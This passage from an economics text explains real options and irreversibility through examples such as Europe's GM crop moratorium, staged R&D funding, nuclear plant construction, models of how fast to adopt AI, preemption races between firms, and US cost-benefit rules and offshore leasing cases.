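Other early spending makes a later choice possible or more reliable. Suppose late protection fails 40 percent of the time, so waiting costs 40 and early protection costs 30. If the buyer could make late protection fully reliable by spending 5 now on designs and a trained crew, preparing and then waiting would cost 25, less than either alternative. The preparation would be worth up to 10. It is also a sunk cost, but much smaller than the cost of full protection.

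### Genetically modified crops in Europe

In October 1998 the European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops, a precaution that looked easy to reverse. No law required the halt, but several governments refused to support approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labeling and tracing. The halt ended in May 2004, when the European Commission approved a type of sweet corn for import.

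Demont, Wesseler and Tollens (2004), in *Biodiversity versus transgenic sugar beet*, examined a sugar beet that tolerates weedkiller, so farmers can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. If the beet proved harmful, farmers could stop planting it, but they could not recall genes that had spread to wild beets. Using a real options model, the economists estimated that keeping the beet out cost about €169 million a year in lost benefits. Because nobody knew how large the irreversible harm would be, they calculated how large it would have to be to justify that loss, much as Fisher and colleagues had done for Hells Canyon. They concluded that keeping the beet out was correct if households valued the harm at an average of about €1 a year or more.

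The euro is a threshold, so its small size doesn't show how large the harm is. Opponents of the crop could easily believe that the harm to them exceeded a euro, and supporters could reply that nobody had demonstrated any lasting harm. A survey of what households would pay might not settle the argument, because many people object to such crops for reasons unrelated to permanent damage.

Some of the harm was probably reversible as well. British field trials published in 2003 found fewer weeds and fewer of some insects in fields of weedkiller-tolerant beet, but farmers could presumably bring many of them back by spraying differently. Reversible harm of this kind is a reason to value the beet less, but it doesn't justify an extra margin for irreversibility.

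A more serious problem is that a real options model assumes the halt is temporary and that regulators will release the beet if the evidence is good enough. Twenty years after the halt ended, farmers in the EU still could not plant the beet. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States, citing a lack of acceptance in much of Europe. If a halt drives away the companies that would later supply the crop, part of the loss is permanent too, and an estimate of yearly losses to farmers and consumers leaves that part out.

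### A checklist

Comparing K₁ with p(K₂ + fD) shows which irreversibility matters more, and rough estimates are often enough. These questions help to make those estimates and to identify what the formula leaves out.

- Will the information arrive before the last moment for late action, and could it change the decision? If not, there is no reason to wait for it.
- How much of the early spending would be lost if the danger proved unreal? What counts is the resale value or the cost of reversing the policy, not how long the equipment lasts.
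- If the danger is real, how likely is late action to fail, and how fast does that chance grow? When the damage is very large, this number usually decides the matter.
- Does harm build up steadily during the wait, or could it suddenly pass a point of no return? Models of steady harm make waiting look safer than it is in the second case.
- How long would protection take to build? Late action starts to work only when construction ends, and a project that its owner can abandon halfway may be worth starting early.
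- Are some of the measures cheap enough to take now, or is there a small expense that would make late action more reliable? Either may be better than both full protection and doing nothing.
- Has the analysis counted anything twice? The size of permanent damage and the benefits lost during a delay already belong in the ordinary comparison.
- Who will make the later decision, and will they really act on the evidence? If a pause tends to become permanent, or late protection never gets built, the option to decide later is worth much less than the calculation suggests.

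## Learning that comes only from acting

Most of the examples so far involve passive learning, in which information arrives whether or not anyone acts. The price of widgets settles next year, and the biologists finish their study while the valley stays wild. In active learning, information comes only from acting, or comes faster the more one acts. A company has to test a drug to find out whether it works, for example. If all the useful information has to come from acting, the prospect of learning more is no reason to wait.

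### Paying for the first stage

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, studied projects that a sponsor pays for in stages and can stop at any point. The benefits come only at the end, but each stage reveals more about how large they will be. Like the two-stage factory, such a project can be worth starting even if finishing it would lose money on average. Here, though, the information comes only from doing the work, whereas the factory's owner would have learned the price of widgets anyway.

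Suppose a new engine takes two stages to develop. The first costs $10 million, the second costs $40 million, and the finished engine will be worth $40 million on average. A company that had to commit to both stages would lose $10 million on average. But the first stage produces a prototype, which will show whether the engine is worth $70 million or $10 million, with each equally likely. The company will pay for the second stage only if the engine is worth $70 million, and that stage will then gain it $30 million. A one-half chance of that gain is worth $15 million, so after paying for the prototype, the company can expect to gain $5 million on average by starting the project.

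Half the time, the company will spend $10 million and get nothing back. Weitzman, Newey and Rabin (1981), in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, use an example of the same form and argue that this money is not wasted, because the chance to stop early makes the project worth starting.

The same uncertainty would favor waiting if the company could learn the engine's value next year without building a prototype. It would then spend the full $50 million only in the good case. Ignoring discounting, waiting would be worth $10 million, twice as much as starting now.

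Roberts and Weitzman also give a general rule for a sponsor who can review the project continuously. Let C be the expected cost of finishing it, B the benefit that the sponsor currently expects, and σ the standard deviation of that benefit. If σ shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost, the sponsor should continue as long as

C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ B],

where Y is normally distributed with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The right-hand side is the average of all the values of Y that are at least B. Suppose finishing will cost $10 million. With no uncertainty, the expected benefit must be at least $10 million. With a standard deviation of $5 million, $7.9 million is enough, and with $10 million, $3 million is enough. With a standard deviation of $20 million, the sponsor should continue even if the expected benefit is about −$10 million. It expects the finished project to be harmful,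 but it can stop before finishing, and the next stages might bring very good news.

Some spending produces only information. Roberts and Weitzman mention seismic tests, which don't change how much oil is in the ground. Suppose an oil field is equally likely to bring a profit of $20 million or a loss of $30 million. Drilling without a test would lose $5 million on average. But paying $3 million for a test that revealed the outcome, and drilling only if it was profitable, would bring an expected gain of $7 million.

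Weitzman and colleagues applied the rule to liquid fuel made from coal, which many American politicians wanted to produce on a huge scale after the oil crises of the 1970s. Building three to five full-sized plants would require about $10 billion in subsidies and remove most of the uncertainty about costs. If the government had to decide once and for all, the fuel would need to be about $2.50 a barrel cheaper than oil to justify the subsidies. If it could stop partway, the program would be worth starting even if the fuel looked likely to cost up to $11 a barrel more than oil.

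The estimated difference was $14, so the program failed the test if that gap lasted. It passed if oil prices rose by more than 1.5 percent a year and only coal costs rose with them, or by more than 3.2 percent a year if half of all costs rose with them. Oil prices instead fell in the mid-1980s. Under the rule, that would have been a reason to stop the program, but it doesn't show that starting it would have been a mistake.

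### What time reveals and what only building reveals

Large construction projects involve both active and passive learning. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) separates technical uncertainty from input-cost uncertainty. Technical uncertainty is about how much work a project will take, and a builder resolves it only by building. Input-cost uncertainty is about the price of labor and materials and what regulators will require, and these costs keep changing whether or not anyone builds.

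In one of Pindyck's examples, a project will be worth $2.80 when finished. The builder must first spend $1, which has an even chance of completing the project. Otherwise, it needs another $4. The expected cost of finishing is $3, so the project appears to lose 20 cents. But the builder can abandon it if it needs the extra $4. Starting therefore gives an even chance of $2.80, worth $1.40 on average, minus the initial $1, for an expected gain of 40 cents.

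In the second example, a project is worth $3.20 and costs $3 today. Next year the cost will be either $2 or $4, with equal probability, and the interest rate is zero. Building now gains 20 cents. Waiting, and building only if the cost falls, gains 60 cents on average.

Input-cost uncertainty usually has a larger effect than technical uncertainty. In one example, a project will be worth $10 million, the firm can spend at most $2 million a year on it, and the interest rate is 5 percent. With no uncertainty, the project is worth starting if its expected cost is below $8.9 million. Technical uncertainty with a standard deviation of half the expected cost raises this limit to about $10.9 million, while input-cost volatility of 20 percent a year lowers it to $4.9 million.

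Pindyck used the model to examine American nuclear power plants at the end of 1982, three years after the accident at Three Mile Island. A kilowatt of capacity was worth about $2,000 and would cost an average of $1,435 to build over about ten years. The table shows the highest expected cost at which a utility should have been willing to build.

| Technical uncertainty (standard deviation) | Stable input costs | Input-cost volatility of 7 percent | Input-cost volatility of 20 percent |
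|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,550 | $1,251 | $867 |
| 46 percent of expected cost | $1,881 | $1,293 | $887 |

The average plant was worth building if input costs were stable, but at either level of input-cost volatility it was better to wait. Most of this volatility came from unpredictable changes in regulation, which a utility could observe without starting construction. At the higher level, a utility should have stopped work on an average plant that was less than about 40 percent complete. One Indiana utility canceled a plant that was 35 percent complete.

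These figures assume that a utility can stop and restart construction at no cost. If stopping is expensive, a utility has less reason to halt a half-built plant and more reason to be careful about starting one.

### Developing land to learn about it

Arrow and Fisher assumed that a planner learns just as much about a wild valley whether or not anyone develops it. Miller and Lad (1984) challenged this assumption in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*. As Graham-Tomasi explains their point, the planner may learn more by developing, because finding out how much oil lies under a wilderness requires drilling there.

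Suppose a wilderness is worth $60 million if it stays wild. An oil field there would be worth either $100 million or nothing, with equal probability, and would destroy the wilderness. Developing it is worth $50 million on average, so a planner who expects to learn nothing leaves the land alone. But a single exploratory well and its road would do only $10 million of permanent damage. The planner could then get $100 million by developing the field if the well finds oil, or keep a wilderness worth $50 million if it doesn't. Drilling the well is therefore worth $75 million on average, $15 million more than leaving the land alone, so the information justifies the permanent damage.

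The argument depends on being able to develop part of the land. A planner who could only develop everything or nothing would learn about the oil too late to use the knowledge. Fisher and Hanemann considered several assumptions about learning in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled* (1987) and called the finding that quasi-option value is positive "surprisingly robust." Graham-Tomasi adds that people often learn more from land by conserving it, which strengthens the case for caution.

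### Waiting for someone else to go first

If one person's experiment teaches everyone, each person would prefer that someone else pay for it. Suppose two companies own neighboring tracts of seabed. Either both tracts contain oil or neither does, with equal probability. A well costs $40 million and yields $100 million if there is oil, so drilling now is worth $10 million on average. But if a company lets its neighbor drill first, it can wait for the result and drill a year later only if the neighbor finds oil. At 10 percent interest, waiting is worth about $27 million today.

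Both companies would therefore rather go second. If they can't agree on an order and they follow the same strategy, each has only a 5 percent chance of drilling each year. At that rate, drilling now and waiting are equally good, so neither company can do better by changing its plan. On average, more than nine years pass before anyone drills. Each company's expected gain is $10 million, the same as if it had no neighbor to learn from, because the delay cancels the benefit of learning from the neighbor's well. A single owner of both tracts would drill one immediately and drill the other if the first struck oil, for an expected gain of $37 million.

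Christophe Chamley and Douglas Gale analyzed this sort of strategic delay in a 1994 article. In a 1996 study of exploratory wells in the Gulf of Mexico, Kenneth Hendricks and Robert Porter found that the timing of drilling fit better with models in which leaseholders act separately than with models in which they coordinate. Kellogg avoided this complication by studying Texas fields with a single operator.

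Weitzman and colleagues considered this problem the only truly convincing argument for subsidizing coal-based fuel. The first company to build a full-sized plant would pay for the experiment, while the whole industry would learn from the result. A company might therefore decline to build even if the expected benefits to society exceeded the cost. A subsidy or an agreement to share the cost of the first plant can correct this.

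### Two models of AI adoption

Economists have reached opposite conclusions about how fast society should adopt AI, largely because they disagree about where information about its harms will come from.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Let p be the probability that there will ever be a disaster, and λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive if there is going to be one. As time passes without a disaster, p falls at the rate

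dp/dt = −λp(1 − p).

A sector should adopt the technology once the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage should adopt it first.

In their numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20 percent, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it, and the yearly damage in each would be between one and five times its output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent. Under these assumptions, their formula implies that no sector should adopt the new technology for about 18 years, half should have adopted it after 35 years, and all should have after about 43. Adoption starts slowly and accelerates as people become more confident that the technology is safe.

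If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year instead, adoption should begin sooner, after about 9 years, but finish later, after about 59. Faster improvement makes the technology more useful but also makes a disaster more damaging, because the damage grows with the technology's power. Acemoglu and Lensman are slightly more guarded in the version they published in 2024. They describe the best path as "typically" accelerating, and say that faster growth calls for slower adoption if the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity.

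Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that people discover harms by using AI. In the paper's two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. That chance rises from zero with no adoption to one with full adoption.

Let b be the benefit of full adoption in each period, d the damage if AI is harmful, and δ the weight on the second period. Without learning, society should adopt AI only if the probability of harm is below b/d. If harms appear through use and adoption is reversible, the limit rises to

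(1 + δ)b/(d + δb).

(The 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but its equations require a plus.) With a benefit of 1, damage of 3 and a weight of 0.9, the limit rises from 33 to 49 percent. Society accepts an expected loss in the first period because it will then learn whether AI is harmful and can stop if it is.

The next table uses the same figures to show how much of the economy should adopt AI in the first period. In the last row, researchers have a 50 percent chance of discovering any harm, no matter how much people use AI.

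| How people discover harm | 30 percent chance of harm, reversible | 30 percent chance of harm, irreversible | 35 percent chance of harm, reversible | 35 percent chance of harm, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | 100 percent | 100 percent | None | None |
| Through use | 100 percent | 59 percent | 100 percent | 46 percent |
| Through research alone | 100 percent | None | None | None |

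When adoption is reversible, learning through use is a reason to adopt more or makes no difference. When adoption is irreversible, the effect depends on what society would have done without learning. At a 30 percent chance of harm, society would have adopted AI everywhere, but when it can learn from use, it should keep AI out of 41 percent of the economy in case of bad news. At 35 percent, it would have adopted none, but should now adopt some in order to learn. Adopting in order to learn makes sense only over a narrow range, because irreversible adoption is not worth the risk once the chance of harm exceeds about 37 percent. Gans's formula gives a limit of 42 percent, but it does not compare partial adoption with never adopting.

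The disagreement comes from Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that the number of sectors using the technology does not affect when a disaster arrives, or therefore what people learn from its absence. They made this assumption mostly for simplicity, and they acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning or increase the danger. Gans calls their assumption "lab learning" and shows that it also creates a case for delay in his own model if adoption is irreversible. In the version of his article published in 2025, Gans still concludes that learning through use generally favors faster adoption.

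Neither assumption suits every harm. Gans accepts that laboratories can test drugs and building materials well, because these behave much the same outside the laboratory. Testing how AI will affect people is harder, because they change their behavior in response. Students might lose motivation when AI makes their work harder to assess, or they might learn more from personal tutoring, and a short experiment could miss both effects. But researchers do not need to release a model to the public to find out whether it will help someone write malicious software. Pausing AI development raises a similar question of whether safety researchers need more capable systems to make progress.

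Gans also assumes that information grows in proportion to use, so society can learn a lot only by adopting AI widely. If a trial covering 5 percent of the economy were instead certain to reveal any harm, it would be worth 0.55 in the units of the example, given a 35 percent chance of harm and irreversible adoption. Under the same conditions, but with information proportional to use, the best plan is to adopt AI in 46 percent of the economy, and it is worth only 0.09. If a small amount of use reveals most of the information, society has no reason to choose between rapid adoption and waiting. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends running small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited, instead of pausing AI development.

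### Small trials before full commitment

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), the venture capital investor Tewari compares three choices for a firm, which can deploy AI across its business now, wait a year, or run a pilot and then decide. AI will be better next year, but a firm that has already built its systems around today's AI will capture only part of the improvement.

Suppose a firm can deploy AI at a cost of 100. Today's AI would earn it 60 a year, and next year's will earn either 80 or 160, with equal probability. There are only two years and no discounting. If the firm deploys now, it captures a quarter of any improvement. A pilot costs 5 and earns nothing itself, but the firm learns enough from it to earn 20 percent more from AI next year.

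| Choice today | Original case | Next year's AI earns 30 more in both cases | The pilot teaches nothing useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 35 | 42.5 | 35 |
| Wait | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Run a pilot, then decide | 41 | 75 | 25 |

Faster progress makes every choice more valuable, but it adds the least to the value of deploying immediately. In the second column, waiting becomes worth more than deploying now. The ranking also depends on how easily the firm can upgrade. If early deployment captured half of the improvement instead of a quarter, deploying now would be worth 50 in the original case, more than the pilot.

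This model combines passive and active learning. The firm finds out how good next year's AI is just by waiting, but learns how to use it only through the pilot. The model does not include harm to anyone outside the firm. Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms tend to adopt too quickly when other people bear part of the damage, and a pilot that measures only the firm's own profit would not correct that.

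Developers can also release AI in stages. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a company that chooses between cheap, reversible updates ("patches") and expensive changes that are harder to undo ("pivots"). The company also controls how often it publishes information about performance and safety. The model predicts many patches and few pivots, with a short silence before a major release. If that is right, outsiders will receive the least new information just before the changes that are hardest to reverse. Buhai proposes testing this prediction with companies' release notes and safety reports. The model explains when companies release updates but not whether a staged release uncovers harm, so it supports staging only if someone outside the company can see the results.

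NICE, the body that advises the health service in England on which treatments to provide, can recommend a treatment "only in research", so that patients receive it as part of a study but not as routine care. One reason is that general approval can stop learning about a treatment, because patients who can get it from their own doctor have little reason to join a trial that might assign them the old one.

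This happened in the United States in the 1990s with high-dose chemotherapy and bone marrow transplants for breast cancer. Thousands of women received the treatment outside trials, which made it hard for researchers to recruit enough patients. When several trials finally reported in 1999, most found that women who received the treatment lived no longer than those given standard chemotherapy. In this case, wider use produced less information, the opposite of what Gans assumes, because rapid adoption deprived researchers of the comparison group they needed.

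### When a trial fails

A trial may reveal little about what will happen at full scale. It can miss rare harms. If a product seriously injures one user in 10,000, the chance of even one injury in a trial with 1,000 users is less than 10 percent. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 30,000 users. Other harms appear only when many people use a product at once. One firm that screens job applicants with a flawed AI system may reject some good candidates, who can apply elsewhere. If every firm uses the same system, those candidates may not find work at all, and a trial at a single firm would not reveal that harm.

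If a harm depends on scale, a successful small trial can be worse than none, because it makes people more confident without giving them a good reason. In Tewari's model, a pilot is worth running only if its lessons carry over to full deployment. The alternative is to expand in steps and check for the harm at each one, while it is still possible to go back. This works only if the harm shows up before the next expansion. An effect on children's education that takes ten years to appear won't slow a rollout that doubles every six months.

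A trial can also cause the irreversible harm that it was meant to detect. Field tests of a genetically modified plant may spread its genes to wild relatives. A company can withdraw an AI model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded. Suppose a trial would improve the later decision by an average of $50 million, but has a 1 percent chance of causing unstoppable harm worth $10 billion. The expected loss is $100 million, so the trial is not worth running, even if it is small. If better containment reduced the chance of escape to 0.1 percent, the expected loss would fall to $10 million, and it would be worth paying up to $40 million for that containment.

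## How a rival shrinks the value of waiting

Most of the decision-makers discussed so far could choose when to act, but often a rival wants the same opportunity. Dixit and Pindyck's widget factory is worth $600 if the firm builds now and $773 if it waits a year, so waiting is worth less than building now if the chance of losing the market to a rival during that year exceeds about 22 percent.

That figure is based on the rival's behavior being fixed, but the rival faces the same choice. Suppose two firms could build the factory, there is room for only one, and a coin toss decides which firm builds if both try in the same year. If both wait, each has a 50% chance at an opportunity worth $773, or $386 on average. But a firm that builds while its rival waits gets $600. If the rival tries to build now, a firm that waits gets nothing, while a firm that tries to build now gets $300 on average. Building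 now is better whatever the rival does, so both firms try to build, and the $173 of real option value disappears.

### Racing to be first

Preemption means acting earlier than one otherwise would to keep a rival from acting first. It doesn't require uncertainty. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that when two firms compete, the threat of preemption makes being first worth no more than being second.

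Suppose a new machine costs $1,000 million today, and its price falls by 10 percent a year. The first firm to install one earns an extra $100 million a year until its rival does the same, after which each earns $40 million a year. The interest rate is also 10 percent, and both rates compound continuously.

A firm with no rival would buy the machine after about seven years, when the price fell to $500 million, and its plan would be worth $250 million today. If there is a rival, the rival will do best to buy second, when the price falls to $200 million about 16 years from now. The leader's plan is then worth $130 million and the follower's $40 million.

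Neither firm will agree to buy second on those terms. If one plans to buy at $500 million, the other can buy slightly earlier, at $510 million, and keep nearly all of the leader's gain. The first firm would then rather buy at $520 million, and so on. This stops at $800 million, which the machine's price reaches in a little over two years. Buying at that price is worth $40 million, the same as following later, so neither firm gains by buying earlier. Together the firms make $80 million instead of $170 million.

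Fudenberg and Tirole found that this equality breaks down with more than two firms, when some may do better than others.

### More firms and uncertain prices

Steven Grenadier added uncertainty in a 1996 model of property development. According to *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages*, developers in the model wait while the option is worth more than the advantage of being first, and otherwise rush to build.

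In a later model, from *Option Exercise Games* (Grenadier, 2002), firms add capacity a little at a time as demand changes. Grenadier found that competition drastically erodes the value of the option to wait, so firms invest when the net present value is barely above zero. Suppose that a 1 percent rise in price reduces sales by 2 percent. In a model of this kind, a monopolist expands only when new capacity is worth twice its cost, a premium of 100 percent. With n identical firms the premium is 1/(2n − 1), which is 33 percent for two firms, 11 percent for five and 5 percent for ten. This equals the markup the same firms would charge if demand were certain, so the remaining premium comes from their power over the price.

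Even Grenadier's result may overstate the value of waiting. Back and Paulsen (2009), in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*, pointed out that it holds only if firms do not react to each other's investments. If they do react, one firm can expand early and take the opportunities the others were saving. Back and Paulsen found an equilibrium in which the option to delay is worth nothing and every firm follows the simple net present value rule.

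Even when competition makes the option to wait worthless, firms do not always invest earlier. Leahy's *Investment in Competitive Equilibrium* (1993) showed that firms in a competitive industry may invest at the same price as a firm with no competitors. Suppose a plant costs $100 million, the interest rate is 4 percent, and the price of its product has no trend and a volatility of 20 percent. With no competitors, a plant earning $4 million a year would just cover its cost, but the firm should wait until the plant would earn $8 million a year. In a competitive industry, new firms also enter at $8 million, and their entry keeps the price from rising further, although it can still fall. A plant built then is worth exactly $100 million, while one built when it would earn $5 million a year is worth only $86 million.

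Both kinds of firm wait for the same price, but for different reasons. The firm without competitors would give up a valuable option by investing sooner. The competitive firm has no such option, but it would lose money if it invested sooner, because later entrants will limit how much it can earn in the best outcomes. It has no reason to rush, since entering first would not keep the others out. The widget example is different because there is room for only one factory.

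### When rivals hold back

Competition can even lengthen the wait. In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, Weeds (2000) modeled two firms that could start research on the same invention. The first to succeed gets a patent, whose value changes at random, and the other gets nothing. Starting research does not guarantee success, so a firm that starts second may still win.

The table applies Weeds's equations to research that costs $100 million to start. Each active firm makes the discovery at a hazard rate of 10 percent a year, the interest rate is 4 percent, and the patent's value has no trend. The figures show how much the patent must be worth before research begins.

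| Volatility of the patent's value | One firm, no rival | Rivals that race | Rivals that hold back | Two laboratories with one owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | $280 million | $156 million, then $349 million | Not sustainable | $281 million, then $1,223 million |
| 40 percent | $522 million | $205 million, then $503 million | Both at $896 million | $547 million, then $1,759 million |

At a volatility of 20 percent, the rivals must race. The leader starts when the patent is worth $156 million, not far above the $140 million at which a lone firm would break even. At 40 percent, they may still race, or they may both wait until the patent is worth $896 million, which is much longer than a lone firm would wait.

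The firms hold back because starting early provokes the other firm. Once one firm is doing research, it could win the patent at any time, so its rival has less to gain by waiting and soon starts too. When the patent is worth $503 million, a firm that starts research gets a project worth $109 million after costs, because its rival will start immediately. If both wait until the patent is worth $896 million, each firm's prospects are worth $124 million. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone breaks away and the sprint begins. Fudenberg and Tirole had already found that, even without uncertainty, both firms may adopt a technology late if there is little to gain from preemption.

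Weeds expects firms to delay investing when they can, because both do better that way. But racing to invest first is also an equilibrium, and a firm that expects its rival to race should race too.

A single owner of both laboratories would start one and keep the other in reserve. Weeds concludes that where firms would otherwise race, the benefit of a research joint venture is that it would start later. This is awkward for competition regulators, who usually want a joint venture to show that it will fund work that would not otherwise happen yet.

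### Evidence from the laboratory and from builders

Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, who ran the earlier laboratory experiment on waiting, also ran one with rivals, reported in *Preemption Games* (2008). They recruited 72 students, who each played 10 rounds alone, then 25 in randomly assigned groups of three, then 10 more alone. The investment game was much the same as before, and each student received a private cost between 50 and 80 points in every round. In the groups, the first to invest earned the value minus their cost, and the others earned nothing. Students didn't learn whether a rival had invested until the round ended.

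Keeping costs private should preserve some of the gain from waiting, because nobody knows exactly when the others will move. Anderson and colleagues showed that someone with n rivals and a cost of C should invest at a value no higher than

(nC + 80)/(n + 1).

For a person whose cost is 50, this limit is 65 with one rival, 60 with two and 55 with five. With no rivals, the same person should wait for 75 or 90, depending on how the value moves and how quickly opportunities vanish.

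The students behaved roughly as predicted. Playing alone, they invested at a median value of about 80 in one version of the game and 87 in the other. With two rivals, the median was 66 or 67 in both, so the different conditions in the two versions no longer had a detectable effect. The student with the lowest cost won about 80 percent of the time. Anderson and colleagues conclude in the version of the paper published in 2010 that competition "drastically lowers" the value at which people invest. The drop would have been even larger if the students playing alone had waited as long as they should have.

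The students in groups first demanded a profit of about 7 or 8 points, close to the best fixed margin, but accepted less as the rounds went on. Practice had the opposite effect in the earlier experiment, where people without rivals learned to be more patient.

Property developers also seem to respond to competition. Bulan, Mayer and Somerville (2006), in *Irreversible Investment, Real Options, and Competition*, studied condominium projects in Vancouver. When the volatility of returns rose by one standard deviation, developers were 13 percent less likely to build, about the same effect as a 9 percent fall in prices. But having more potential competitors nearby canceled the effect of project-specific risk. Risk aversion alone does not easily explain this, since competitors do not make a project safer. Competitors do not choose their locations at random, though, so neighborhoods with many developers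 may differ in other ways that affect when people build.

### What makes rivals rush

When the leader buys depends mostly on how much a firm gains by being first. In the machine example, the leader buys at $800 million if each firm will earn $40 million a year once both have the machine. If each would earn $80 million a year, the leader would wait until the price fell to $600 million. If the follower would earn nothing, the leader would buy immediately for $1,000 million and make no profit.

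The reward for moving first also depends on whether it keeps the rival out. *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion* tests this with American drive-in theaters between 1945 and 1957. In a small market, everyone knows that few theaters will open, and in a large one, several will open whatever the first owner does. An early theater can deter a competitor only in mid-sized markets, so preemption should affect the timing of entry only there.

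Firms' ability to see each other's moves can also either discourage or encourage early investment. In the patent example with high volatility, the firms hold back because each would notice if the other started. If a firm could start secretly when the patent was worth $503 million, its rival would keep waiting for $896 million, and the project would be worth $171 million instead of $109 million. Holding back is worth only $124 million, so secrecy would bring back the race. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) likewise finds that slow news of a rival's decision to stop can prolong a race whose failure harms everyone. But visibility can encourage preemption, as in Back and Paulsen's model, because an early investment discourages only those rivals who know about it.

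Finally, the follower may learn from the leader. Suppose the second firm to install the machine could copy the first and pay 36 percent less than the going price. The leader would then buy at $500 million, as a firm without a rival would, and each firm would gain $62.5 million. If copying saved more than 36 percent, each would prefer to go second, and they could end up like the two oil companies that waited years for each other to drill.

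## Irreversible and catastrophic harm in cost-benefit rules

A government that owns a forest or a stretch of seabed can usually wait, because no rival can take it. Option value should therefore matter more to governments than to most firms. Official guidance in the United States and Britain includes the idea, but agencies seldom calculate the value of waiting.

### Reporting what cannot be undone

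Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, American federal agencies must publish a statement before taking any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement must list any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments" of resources, a duty that Congress narrowed in 2023 to federal resources. The agency doesn't have to avoid these commitments or estimate the value of the flexibility lost. The Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that the act doesn't prohibit an unwise decision as long as the agency is informed when it makes it.

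The phrase has had more effect on when agencies must do their studies. In 1983 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered oil leases that the Forest Service planned to issue in Idaho and Wyoming. Some of the leases gave the government no right to forbid drilling later. The court held that issuing those leases would be an irreversible commitment, so the Forest Service had to study the effects first. The full study could wait for leases that let the government refuse drilling later.

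From 1986, regulations under the National Environmental Policy Act required federal agencies to discuss unlikely catastrophes if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis. The White House Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its regulations in 2025, leaving agencies to follow their own procedures. That year the Supreme Court also told judges to defer substantially to agencies about what an environmental impact statement should cover.

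### Circular A-4 and the EPA

Circular A-4 is the guide to cost-benefit analysis that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gives to agencies writing major regulations. OMB issued it in 2003 and replaced it in November 2023. In January 2025, the White House's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* instructed OMB to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one, which is still in force in 2026.

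Both versions recommend real options analysis, but they focus on different kinds of irreversibility. Under the 2003 version, an agency can count the lost option to delay as a cost of acting immediately if time will reduce the uncertainty and some costs are irreversible. Its example of an irreversible cost is a sunk investment, such as equipment that a factory must buy to comply with a rule. Such costs are mainly a reason to postpone regulation, although the agency must also consider any harm to health or the environment during the delay.

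OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) instead used exhaustible resources and endangered species as examples. It warned that delay may be especially costly when a rule protects against irreversible harm, because preserving a resource also preserves future uses that nobody knows about yet. An analyst who follows either version properly should consider both kinds of irreversibility, but the examples may affect which kind they look for.

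Neither version requires the calculation. The 2023 text says real options analysis "may be useful" in some situations. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's comment on the draft, *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions*, criticized it for applying the method too narrowly. Both versions call for a formal analysis of uncertainty if a rule's yearly effects reach $1 billion, so for the largest rules, analysts may already have some of the probabilities that an option calculation needs.

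The 2010 edition of the Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines explained quasi-option value but described it as generally hard to quantify, and suggested discussing it in words where relevant. The third edition (EPA, 2024) cites the 2023 circular in support of counting all of a policy's benefits and costs. The White House revoked that circular the following month.

The EPA has since stopped counting even some ordinary benefits. Milford (2026) describes a proposal to relax pollution controls on plants that sterilize medical equipment and other products. The agency estimated how much the industry would save but declined to quantify the harm from greater exposure to ethylene oxide, which causes cancer. If the agency omits direct health effects, it is unlikely to calculate the value of learning more about them.

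### The offshore oil case

Every five years, the Interior Department decides which parts of the seabed it may lease to oil companies. Livermore (2013) argued that officials treat each decision as a choice between leasing now and never leasing. Leasing a tract today gives up the option to lease it later, when people may know more about oil prices, drilling costs and environmental damage. Ignoring that option leads the government to lease too early.

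Suppose the oil under a tract is worth $100 million after the cost of extracting it. Drilling will cause either $20 million or $140 million in environmental damage, with equal probability. Leasing now is worth $20 million on average. If Interior will learn which it is in five years, it can wait and lease only if the damage is low. At a 3 percent discount rate, that plan is worth about $35 million, so Interior should wait.

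The Center for Sustainable Economy, a nonprofit in Oregon, challenged Interior's offshore leasing program for 2012 to 2017, and Livermore argued the case. The program included 15 possible sales, 12 in the Gulf of Mexico and 3 off Alaska. The center claimed that Interior was legally required to quantify the value of delay, because federal law made it weigh the timing of leases and earlier rulings made it quantify costs where possible.

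In *Center for Sustainable Economy v. Jewell* (2015), the D.C. Circuit agreed that delaying offshore drilling has a real economic benefit, because drilling becomes cheaper and safer and scientists learn more about the harm from fossil fuels. But the court rejected the center's claim that the Interior Department had to quantify this benefit. Interior had already considered it qualitatively, and had scheduled lease sales in two Arctic seas late in the program to gather more information first. The center could not point to an established method for calculating the benefit, and it acknowledged that Interior had never tried to do so. A calculation would have required forecasts of progress in drilling, shipping, oceanography and alternative energy.

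The judges called their holding narrow. They wrote that ignoring the method might have been irrational if it had been well established. One judge dissented, but only because he doubted that the center had the right to sue.

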